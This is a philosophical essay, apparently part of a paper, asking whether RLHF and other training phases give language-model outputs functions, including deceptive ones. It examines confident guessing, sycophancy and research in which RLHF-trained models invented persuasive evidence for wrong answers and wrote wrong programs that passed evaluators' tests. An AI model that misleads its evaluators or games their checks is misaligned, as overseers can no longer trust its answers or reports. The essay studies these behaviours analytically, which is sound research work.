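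The WD-40 example needs a qualification, because selection can preserve a product without changing it. Suppose the company had tried several cheaper formulas and rejected them because they lubricated badly. The original formula would be unchanged, but it would remain on sale partly because it lubricates. On a modern-history theory, lubrication would then be one of its functions. Similarly, RLHF could leave the answer "Warsaw" as probable as before and still give it a new function, if reviewers had rejected other answers for being wrong. So we can't measure how many functions fine-tuning has added by counting the answers it has changed.

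Grzankowski and colleagues also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both work by predicting tokens, so prediction alone doesn't explain why the baseball model can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't give instructions for whisking an egg. This is a good reason not to describe models as mere token predictors, but it gives little reason to credit fine-tuning with new functions, because different pretraining text alone could produce the same difference.

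### The marginality objection

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, raises the main objection to relying on fine-tuning. He agrees that pretraining alone does not give a model functions that involve the world. A model could plausibly learn to predict text impressively well in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. But he finds it odd to claim that fine-tuning is what makes a system's states about the world. He thinks fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure for improving performance on particular tasks, and is not the reason models are so impressive.

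His evidence is that large models were already impressive without fine-tuning. People who used GPT-3 as a chatbot before it was fine-tuned could see this. GPT-3 also improved on the best previous results in a range of language tasks, even those of earlier models that had been fine-tuned.

Grindrod objects to a claim about meaning, but the objection could be extended to functions. If a function is supposed to explain why something exists, and pretraining explains nearly everything a model can do, then pretraining would seem to be the phase that gives the model's outputs their functions.

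This conflates two questions. One is why a model has an ability, such as writing fluent and relevant sentences about history. The other is why it uses that ability to produce a particular type of output, and why that type has survived. Pretraining may explain almost all of the ability while fine-tuning is an important part of the explanation of the output.

Human tooth-baring illustrates the difference. The muscles and nerves that move the lips have a long evolutionary history, nearly all of it unrelated to expressing anger. Selection for expressing anger may have changed them very little. On Griffiths's account, the function of tooth-baring is nevertheless now to express anger.

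In the case of the bridge engineer, pretraining taught the model to write a sentence giving a year of birth, and without it reviewers would have had no guesses to judge. But suppose guesses would have almost disappeared by the end of RLHF if reviewers had consistently preferred "I don't know". Then the reviewers' preference for guesses is part of why the model still guesses.

Modern-history definitions concern this second kind of explanation. Neither Godfrey-Smith's definition nor Griffiths's sets a minimum for how much recent selection contributes to a trait's existence, so a phase of training can give an output a function while adding little to the model's general ability.

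Grindrod's objection does hold for habits that fine-tuning never puts at risk. By the end of pretraining, a model hardly ever misspells "Warsaw", so reviewers may never see a misspelling to reject. If the spelling is that entrenched, the significant period of training for it extends back into pretraining, and so does the source of its function. The same may be true of much of what makes models seem impressive, including their grammar.

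Grindrod's own account of meaning is also compatible with functions that come from fine-tuning. He argues that a model's outputs are meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists. On this account, the numeral "1847" would name a year whichever phase of training made the model write it. But its meaning would not settle whether the answer's function is to inform people, impress them or merely match the usual form of a biography.

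### How marginal fine-tuning is

Grindrod describes pretraining as usually the most significant step in computing power, time or cost. His examples mostly concern GPT-3, which dates from 2020. He expects GPT-4 to support the same conclusion, but notes that OpenAI's technical paper focused on a version of GPT-4 already trained with RLHF.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that since their 2023 draft, fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do. That makes it risky to apply a conclusion about GPT-3 to current models. But this is a judgement about capabilities, so it does not show that pretraining no longer uses more computing power than fine-tuning. To settle that for a particular model, we would need to know how much computing power its developer used for each phase.

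Even with an exact figure, we could not tell which phase gave an output its function. In the earlier example, 20,000 updates of post-training could cover the whole significant period of a common guess but less than a tenth of a rarer habit's. If pretraining took a million updates, those 20,000 would be about 2% of the total, yet a common guess that survived them would have done so because of something in post-training.

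Extending post-training to a million updates, half of the total, would cover more than four of the rarer habit's periods. Post-training's share of updates therefore matters only because a larger share usually means more opportunities to replace an old habit.

Computing power is also a poor measure of those opportunities. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate answers for scoring, which uses computing power without changing the weights. The developer might also use almost all of it for training on mathematics and programming. Even a large phase of this kind might never include a question about an obscure engineer, and would then affect guesses about engineers only through side effects on shared weights. But a short phase that repeatedly tested whether the model would output "I don't know" instead of a guess could give either kind of output a new function.

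### Identical models with different histories

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) raises a different doubt. He argues that a fine-tuned model is still a model of how words are distributed in human language, only "slightly skewed". He imagines a controversial politician called Boris Frump. Asked to continue "Boris Frump is a", a pretrained model might be equally likely to produce high praise or a crude insult. If RLHF reviewers are told to favour neutral answers, the model may continue with "a well-known politician". But he points out that ordinary training could have produced the same result if the corpus had contained enough extra texts by reviewers or users.

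A simple calculation shows how this could work. During RLHF, developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities. If p₀ is the pretrained probability of a response, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best balance between reward and penalty gives the response a probability of

p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 1,000 texts in the corpus contain the words "Boris Frump is a", and that 499 continue with praise, 499 with an insult and 2 with the neutral phrase. If the neutral phrase earns about 9.16β more than the others, RLHF raises its probability from 0.2% to 95%. Adding 18,960 neutral texts to the corpus before pretraining would have the same effect, because 18,962 of the 19,960 texts would then be neutral.

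Any set of probabilities could match the frequencies in some corpus, so in principle pretraining on the right corpus could produce a model like any tuned one. Shanahan adds that, with an astronomical number of reviewers and enough time, RLHF could start with random tokens, reward occasional fragments such as "the cat", and eventually produce a model like a pretrained one. He concludes that the final product matters more than the process that made it when we consider a model's functionality, though he grants that the process matters too.

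"Functionality" here seems to mean what a model does, which is closer to Cummins's causal-role functions than to proper functions. An etiological theorist can agree that two models with the same weights do the same things, but deny that their outputs must have the same proper functions.

Suppose two developers end up, by coincidence, with models whose weights are identical. Model A was pretrained and then trained with RLHF, in which reviewers preferred confident guesses because the guesses made them wrongly believe that the model knew the answer. Model B was only pretrained, on a corpus in which questions about obscure people were usually followed by a precise date. The dates came from reference books and were correct. When a user of each model asks about the bridge engineer, both models say he was born in 1847, and both users believe it.

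On a modern-history theory, Model A's guess is deceptive in Artiga and Paternotte's sense, because its function is to create a false impression. Model B's guess is false but not deceptive, because its function is to continue text in the usual way. The models' answers about Poland's capital could also differ in function. If RLHF had selected Model A's answers about capitals for being true, its answer "Warsaw" would no longer perform its function after the capital moved to Kraków, while Model B's identical answer would still do what pretraining selected it for.

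Shanahan's version of the altered corpus differs slightly from Model B's because he imagines that reviewers or users wrote the extra texts. If they kept only the texts that impressed them, impressing people would help explain why those texts were in the corpus, and so why the model imitates them. Someone who allows functions to pass from text to model by copying could say that the imitations have the function of impressing people, even though the model never went through RLHF. A corpus can therefore give outputs some of the same history that a reward would. To get two models with clearly different functions, we have to specify why the texts were in the corpus as well as how many there were.

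The theorist must also distinguish a coincidental match from a copy. If a company copies Model A's weights onto a thousand computers, all thousand models share Model A's history, so their guesses inherit the function of Model A's guesses, much as a zebra's heart inherits its function from earlier hearts. Model B's weights match theirs only by coincidence, so its guesses do not have that function.

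Accepting different functions for identical models has drawbacks. We could not find out which guess is deceptive by testing the models, because they would respond in the same way to every test. We would instead need records of the training data and rewards, which developers may not have kept or published. The difference also gives users no reason to trust one model more than the other, since their answers are equally reliable.

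But etiological theories already have this consequence outside AI. If chance assembled a perfect copy of a zebra, the copy's heart would pump blood as well as the original's, but the fact that earlier hearts pumped blood would not explain why the copy has one. An undyed lump of Play-Doh might have the same ingredients as a lump of the old wallpaper cleaner, but we would still say the manufacturer made one as a toy and the other to clean walls.

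Shanahan's description of the tuned model also relies on the model's history. He says that a user who prompts it is really asking which words, among those that users and raters would most approve of, are most likely to come next. If the altered corpus could have produced the same weights without any raters, the weights don't make this description better than one that leaves out approval. The description is appropriate because approval helped to shape the model.

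We can also learn from the history what would have prevented the guess. Better-informed reviewers could have stopped Model A from acquiring the habit. Model B had no reviewers, so its developer would have had to train it on different text.

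## Whether later training erases earlier functions

Before reviewers judge a model's confident guesses, pretraining may have given those guesses the function of continuing text the way such text usually continues. RLHF may then reward them for impressing reviewers, and a later phase may reward neither effect. On modern-history theories, functions can lapse, so each phase could erase those that earlier phases established. But a model can also keep an output, and the internal machinery that produces it, for reasons unrelated to the output's old function.

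### Four outcomes

Call the function that guesses got from pretraining "matching text", and suppose that a later phase of training has just ended. Four things could have happened:

1. The output and its function have both gone. Training has made guesses so rare that there is hardly anything left to have a function.
2. The output survives as a vestige. The model still guesses, but neither matching text nor any other effect of guesses has earned a reward for a significant period of training.
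3. A new function has replaced the old one. Guesses no longer earn anything by matching text, but they have recently earned rewards by impressing reviewers.
4. The output has both functions. Training still rewards guesses for matching text, and now also rewards them for impressing reviewers.

If the model still guesses, we can't tell from how often it guesses whether the guesses have kept their old function. Griffiths finds similar cases among human artifacts. Some features of classical stone architecture derive from building in wood, and Maori carvers make pendants in the shape of fish-hooks. Both would have died out if they had not become decorative, so decoration has replaced their original functions.

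A working mechanism doesn't settle whether an earlier function survives, either. A fish-hook pendant might be strong and sharp enough to catch a fish, but that still wouldn't be why people carve such pendants. Similarly, the weights that produce a precise date may come through RLHF intact, but that doesn't establish what has kept the model giving precise dates.

### A penalty for drifting from the old model

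In RLHF, developers often keep old outputs in place deliberately. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why. If a model trained on reward alone and reached the optimum, it would give only its highest-scoring response. To avoid this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the old model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × D, where D = Σ p log(p / p₀).

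Here p₀ is the old model's probability for a response and p is the new model's. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. The best probabilities follow the same formula as in the Boris Frump example:

p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Call the probabilities in the formula p*. If we rewrite p₀ in terms of p*, the quantity that training maximises becomes

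β log Z − β × Σ p log(p / p*).

The first term does not depend on the model. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best the model can do.

Suppose that, before RLHF, a model answers questions about obscure people with a confident guess 30% of the time, a hedge ("probably around 1850") 60% of the time, and an abstention ("I don't know") 10% of the time. Reviewers find guesses impressive, so a guess gets a reward r of 1 and the other answers get 0. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is e², or about 7.39, for a guess and 1 for the others.

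| | Guess | Hedge | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Multiplied by exp(r/β) | 2.22 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Divided by their sum, 2.92 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The new model guesses about three-quarters of the time. Always guessing would incur too large a penalty for drift. After the penalty, this mixture scores 0.54, compared with 0.40 for always guessing and 0.30 for leaving the old model unchanged. Hedging is still six times as common as abstaining, as it was in the old model, because reviewers rewarded the two equally.

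Korbak and colleagues also show how to fold the penalty into the reward, so that each response's effective reward is r + β log(p₀/p). This raises the reward for responses that the new model gives less often than the old one did, and lowers it for those it gives more often. At the optimum, all three answers have the same effective reward, 0.54, much as Hawks and Doves have equal payoffs in their stable mix.

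Now suppose a neutral phase follows, in which all three answers earn the same reward, so exp(r/β) cancels out. If the developer measures drift from the model that begins this phase, the probabilities stay at 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03. If the developer measures drift from the original model, they return to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Guesses therefore need continued rewards to remain common only when drift is measured from the original model.

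Finally, suppose that reviewers start checking dates and give guesses −1 point, and the developer measures drift from the model after the neutral phase. This multiplies the weight on guesses by e⁻², which cancels the earlier e². The probabilities return to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10.

These results describe an ideal optimum, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a real network may be unable to represent it. A training phase that neither rewards nor penalizes guesses can also change them, because it updates weights that also produce them.

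### What each theory concludes

The table shows what functions guesses have after each phase, assuming that every phase lasts longer than the significant period of training for guesses.

| Phase that has just ended | Share of guesses | Godfrey-Smith, Griffiths and Schwartz | Buller and Garson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.30 | Matching text | Matching text |
| Guesses earn 1 point for impressing reviewers | 0.76 | Impressing reviewers | Both |
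| Neutral phase | 0.76 | None | Both |
| Guesses earn −1 point | 0.30 | None | Both |

Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths agree here because the model gives all three answers often enough for rewards to select between them. During the neutral phase, guesses no longer get extra reward for impressing people, so they eventually become vestiges, even though they are as common as ever.

Buller's theory has no time limit as he states it, so a trait never loses a function. Garson's generalised theory has no explicit limit either, because *Functions and Populations* (2024) defines a function by what "historically caused" a trait to do better than others in a population.

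Schwartz's theory would differ from Godfrey-Smith's on the function of guesses if the reward had made almost every answer a guess. With β at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same reward of 1 point would leave only about five answers in a billion that were not guesses. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, guesses would then eventually lose the function of impressing reviewers, because they would have almost no other answers to compete with. On Schwartz's, they would keep that function for as long as impressing reviewers earned them points.

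If the significant period for guesses is 2,300 updates, as in the earlier example, and the neutral phase lasts only 500, then the rewards for impressing reviewers are still recent, and guesses keep that function on Griffiths' account.

The same can be true after a short phase that penalises guesses. Guesses now make up 30% of the answers, as they did before RLHF, but the reward for impressing reviewers explains why they are still that common. If the model had gone straight from pretraining to the penalty, they would have fallen to about 5%. If the reward falls within the significant period, Griffiths should say that guesses still have the function of impressing reviewers, even though the latest phase made them rarer.

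We also need to know what makes up the score of −1. Reviewers might still give guesses 1 point for sounding knowledgeable but take away 2 for lacking a source. Guesses would then stay at 30%, rather than fall to 5%, because they impress reviewers. Guesses would keep the function of impressing reviewers however long the phase lasted, much as Doves keep the function of avoiding injury.

The penalty for drift actively keeps guesses in place during the neutral phase, but it does not give them a function there, because it is more like accurate copying than maintenance selection. Maintenance selection removes variants because they do something worse, whereas the penalty removes them because they are different. If a side effect pushed the share of guesses down to 70%, the penalty would push it back towards 76%, whether or not guesses impressed reviewers and even if reviewers never saw them. We could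 say that their function is to resemble the old model's answers, but that would not explain why the model gives guesses rather than whatever else the old model might have given.

### Mixing pretraining into RLHF

A developer can also preserve old outputs by continuing to train the model on ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this with InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI made from GPT-3. After noticing that RLHF made the models worse at several standard tests, they added a term to the objective that rewards the model for giving high probability to passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. They used eight passages for every response the reward model scored.

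The table gives results for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage and is scored on how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test (score out of 100) | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
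| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Increasing the penalty for drift did not have the same effect. On their smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues left out the pretraining passages and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. The model never fully recovered on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward dropped significantly. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the prompts used in RLHF, so it does little to directly preserve abilities that those prompts rarely test. The pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

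The two methods also differ in that the penalty for drift selects outputs for matching an earlier model, while mixed-in pretraining selects them for matching text that people have written. Suppose that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and that new writing has begun to reflect this. The penalty would favour "Warsaw", the old model's answer, while pretraining on the new writing would favour "Kraków". Ouyang and colleagues drew their passages from the original pretraining data, so their models could not have shown this difference, though the two methods still selected for different things.

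Mixing pretraining passages into later training can therefore let an old function continue alongside a new one. The model may keep guessing birth dates partly because reviewers like the guesses and partly because biographies usually give a date after "was born in". This depends on how closely training links completing biographies with answering users. If the model can learn to do the two differently, the passages may preserve the function of matching text for its biographies but not for its answers.

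Some evidence suggests that the passages also affected answers to questions. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common myth as the answer. They tested three model sizes with three ways of asking, and in all nine comparisons the models with pretraining mixed in gave fewer true answers than those with RLHF alone. For the smallest model and the plainest way of asking, 30% of answers were true with pretraining mixed in and 55% with RLHF alone, compared with 31% for GPT-3 itself.

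Part of this difference may come from abstaining, since the test counts "I have no comment" as true. When the answers also had to be informative, the models with pretraining mixed in did worse in seven of the nine comparisons. We would expect this if training on ordinary text keeps selecting some likely but false answers. It is not proof, because mixing in pretraining also weakens the relative influence of the reward.

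### What tuning leaves behind

In several studies, researchers have looked inside models for traces of earlier training. The clearest studies use artificial tasks, because the researchers then know exactly what they trained the model to do in each phase. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining were about the letter a, and 0.1% were about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b.

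The fine-tuning data could contain a shortcut, in which b appeared exactly once more than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. The models that had rarely counted b in pretraining did well only on test strings where the shortcut worked, so they seem to have used something like it. A simple probe could still read the number of a's from their internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability.

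They also trained the models to count a again, and the results showed that the models had kept something useful from the old ability. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b but had never been trained on a took about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

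The mechanism for counting a's may still have lost its old function. Where the shortcut worked, fine-tuning reinforced the mechanism because it helped to count b's. On a modern-history theory, this new function could replace the old one of reporting the number of a's. Where there was no shortcut, counting a's no longer helped, and the mechanism could become a vestige if fine-tuning went on long enough. The same probe might find the mechanism in either case.

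It can also be unclear which part of the model gets the new function. Schwartz observes that biologists can sometimes describe a change either as altering an old structure or as adding a new one beside it. Similarly, with the wrapper, we could say that the mechanism for counting a now helps to count b, or that it still only counts a and a new part uses the result. This matters less for outputs, because the model's final answer is the same on both descriptions.

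Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that write simple English stories. They pretrained the models on stories with plot twists and then used several methods to train them not to write twists. After one method, only 12% of the model's stories had a twist. When the researchers trained this model to write twists again, 56% of its stories had one after 30 steps. A comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after as many steps.

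Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are close to multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the researchers judged about 16 stories each time. A single comparison therefore means little, but after 30 steps all six models that had once learned to write twists wrote them more often than the comparison model. Some had never stopped writing twists, and after the least effective treatment 69% of the stories still had one.

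Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT2-medium, a very small language model by current standards, before and after tuning it to prefer inoffensive continuations to offensive ones. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They had already found vectors in the network that make offensive words more likely, so they could check how tuning affected them.

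After tuning, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, and every set compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. The vectors for offensive words were still there, but the tuned model activated them less because small changes throughout the network had shifted its internal state away from the conditions that activate them.

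These vectors still have the causal role of promoting offensive words when active. But tuning favoured responses that avoided using them, and did not select them for this role. On a modern-history theory, promoting such words will stop being their function if this continues for a significant period. Tuning ended after only about 6,000 pairs, however, so pretraining may still count as recent. As with tooth-baring, the small size of the change doesn't help decide whether it does.

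### Size and recency

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining has a lasting effect on a model because it uses much more data than later training. They treat a model as a way of compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, storing that token takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean better compression.

They then consider a model that fits both a large dataset and a small one. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that adding a little new data worsens the fit to both, and that the fit to the small dataset worsens faster, in proportion to how many times smaller it is. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker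 spring further.

Ji and colleagues also report experiments in which further training weakened the effects of alignment quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model behaved roughly as it had after pretraining. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

Even if pretraining influences a model this strongly, it may no longer fix the functions of the model's outputs. The proof treats all the data as one pool and ignores which data came last, so it can't show whether matching text has recently helped to keep a particular output. The order also makes a practical difference. InstructGPT lost nearly 18 points on SQuADv2 after RLHF alone, although RLHF used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining, even when the model's developers mixed in pretraining passages.

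Suppose that RLHF makes confident guesses rare for a significant period, and that later training on programming makes them common again as a side effect. The model may now guess about as often as it did after pretraining. But the programming phase did not reward guesses for matching biographies, so on a modern-history theory they have not regained that function. If the developer had instead brought them back by training on more biographies, matching text would be their function again.

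### Creating outputs or reweighting them

In one sense, RLHF with a penalty for drift only changes how often a model gives outputs it could already give. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by some factor to get the new one, so a response with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

The factor can be very large, however. Ouyang and colleagues normally set β to 0.02. That value would multiply the odds of a response that scored 1 point higher than the others by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At the optimum, a response could become common even if the old model would have given it only once in a billion billion tries, and few people would describe that change as merely adjusting an old habit.

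Training may never get that far, because a response can be rewarded only after the model produces it. InstructGPT's training used about 256,000 scored responses. Even if all of them had answered the same question, a response with a probability of one in a billion would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing. Training could still reach such a response in stages if intermediate responses were more likely and also received some reward.

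Whether we call this creation doesn't matter much for the theory of function. Natural selection also works on existing variants, and it gives them functions by affecting which ones persist. RLHF can therefore give a guess the function of impressing reviewers even if the old model could already easily produce every guess that RLHF rewards.

But reweighting has to change the model. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can imitate a tuned model by filtering the original model's responses. In the earlier example, a program could pass every guess but only a random 13.5% of the other answers, and have the model try again whenever an answer was rejected. Users would then see guesses 76% of the time, as they would after RLHF. The model would still guess 30% of the time, though, because the filter doesn't make later guesses more likely. Its habit of guessing would keep whatever function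 it had before, unless the developer trained the model on the answers that got through.

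## Misleading outputs that begin in pretraining and persist after it

Confident guessing and sycophancy are misleading habits that survive every phase of training in many language models. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with them when they are mistaken. Either habit could be functionally deceptive, but only if misleading people helped to keep it in place. For each phase, we can therefore ask whether these outputs would have done worse in training if they had misled nobody.

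### Why pretraining produces wrong guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

They prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains none. The proof compares writing a valid response with judging whether a given response is valid. A language model can do the judging too, if we count a response as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong responses to the question. Suppose we test these judgements on an even mixture of valid responses from the training text and random errors. If V is the number of valid responses to the question, then

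share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of misjudged responses − V/E − δ.

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it classifies as valid and their frequency in the training text. If there were a gap, the model could lower its pretraining penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test responses will therefore get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

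Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use the share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many never appear. If that share is 20%, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text badly, and pretraining would correct that.

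This explanation does not require anyone to hold a false belief. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, does not even have a separate notion of truth. In that version, a fact is just a statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia.

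Pretraining favours spreading probability over many plausible years for the bridge engineer's birth, perhaps 2% on each of fifty, rather than certainty about one. This fairly reflects how little information the model has. The certainty appears only when the model samples one of those years and writes it in the usual style of a biography. A guess from a model with only pretraining is therefore not deceptive on any of the theories.

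Some falsehoods in the training text may be an exception. Conspiracy theories, for example, may be common there because they persuade people. If functions can pass from text to model by copying, a model's repetition of a conspiracy theory might have the function of misleading. A birth year that the model made up could not inherit that function in this way, because the model did not copy it from the training text.

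### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in exams. They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With this penalty, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is zero, there is no penalty, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

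Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know 60 of the answers. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting two right and 38 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −52 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −280 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3. They would state the threshold in each question's instructions so that a model could adjust its answers to it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and had no such penalty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its rubric might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

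A benchmark's grading could affect the function of a model's guesses, even though the benchmark does not itself change the model's weights. The developer might train the model on similar questions with the same scoring, or train several versions and keep the one with the highest score. The second would be selection among whole models, and every copy of the selected model would inherit its habit of guessing. In both cases, guessing would persist because some guesses are right.

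### Guesses that nobody checks

This explanation suggests an objection to calling guesses deceptive. If training rewarded guesses because they were occasionally right, then their function is to be right, even if they rarely are. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one. A wrong guess would likewise fail to perform its function, and the user's false belief would be a side effect.

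The objection succeeds when training uses an accurate automatic grader, because there is nobody to mislead. It is weaker when the grader is another language model, as in four of the ten benchmarks, because such graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. A guess might then earn points partly by misleading the grader.

The objection fails when human reviewers don't check. A reviewer who never looks up the engineer gives "1847" the same credit whether it is right or wrong, so occasional correctness can't explain the reward. Right and wrong guesses both make the model seem to know the answer. That impression is false even when the date is correct, so the guess misrepresents the model's knowledge and usually the engineer's age too.

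Reviewers might still prefer guesses for reasons other than being misled, such as guidelines that discourage refusals to answer. An experiment could test this by telling some reviewers which answers were guesses. Suppose uninformed reviewers prefer a guess to "I don't know" 80% of the time. If informed reviewers do so only 30% of the time, guesses would have lost out to "I don't know" without the false impression, so misleading reviewers helped to keep them. If informed reviewers still prefer guesses 75% of the time, guesses would have survived almost as well without misleading anyone.

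Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who could program to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

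The reward for answers came from one of two reward models, one trained on evaluations of such arguments and the other on general human preferences. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on problems that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
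|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but they invented more persuasive evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

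No person judged the programs during RLHF, so their function was to pass simple tests. The programs were misleading because the evaluators made the mistake of relying on similar tests, not because misleading anyone had earned them a reward.

The arguments about passages are a better candidate for deception. A reward model trained on people's judgements scored them, much as an apprentice who knew the pigeon breeder's tastes might choose birds for him. If the apprentice keeps long-tailed birds because the breeder wrongly thought them fast, the breeder's mistake still helps to explain why the birds have long tails. Similarly, if the reward model gave higher scores to confident arguments because people had mistaken such arguments for correct ones, those mistakes help to explain why the arguments survived.

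Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples lacked enough information to settle the question, and that the reward models were never given the passages. When they used a newer model and a reward model that could both process the full text, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

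Chandna and colleagues repeated only the experiment with the general reward model, not the study with human evaluators. They report that the original study's first author defended withholding the passage from the reward model because human judges in earlier work had also lacked the whole text. Their criticism makes the figures in the table a poor guide to how much normal RLHF misleads people. But it makes the original experiment a clearer example of selection for being convincing, since a reward model that isn't given the passage can't distinguish a correct answer from a well-argued wrong one.

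Other studies report mixed effects of RLHF on false and misleading outputs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The two increases could have separate causes, so they don't establish that the misleading content led to the higher ratings. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and similar methods reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions. We therefore can't assume that a model's guesses became deceptive just because it went through RLHF.

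### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy since they began to measure it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the early findings. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

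In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its cause in human feedback. In existing preference data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

Yao and colleagues think the two camps were measuring different behaviours. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every pretrained model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking. But mentioning B as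 one of the options had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim, so much of the shift was not deference to anyone.

In the other test, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Most pretrained models rarely abandoned a correct answer. After post-training, every model did so more often, usually more than half the time when it had only slightly favoured that answer. In the Tülu 3 family of models, abandoning correct answers was most common after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage.

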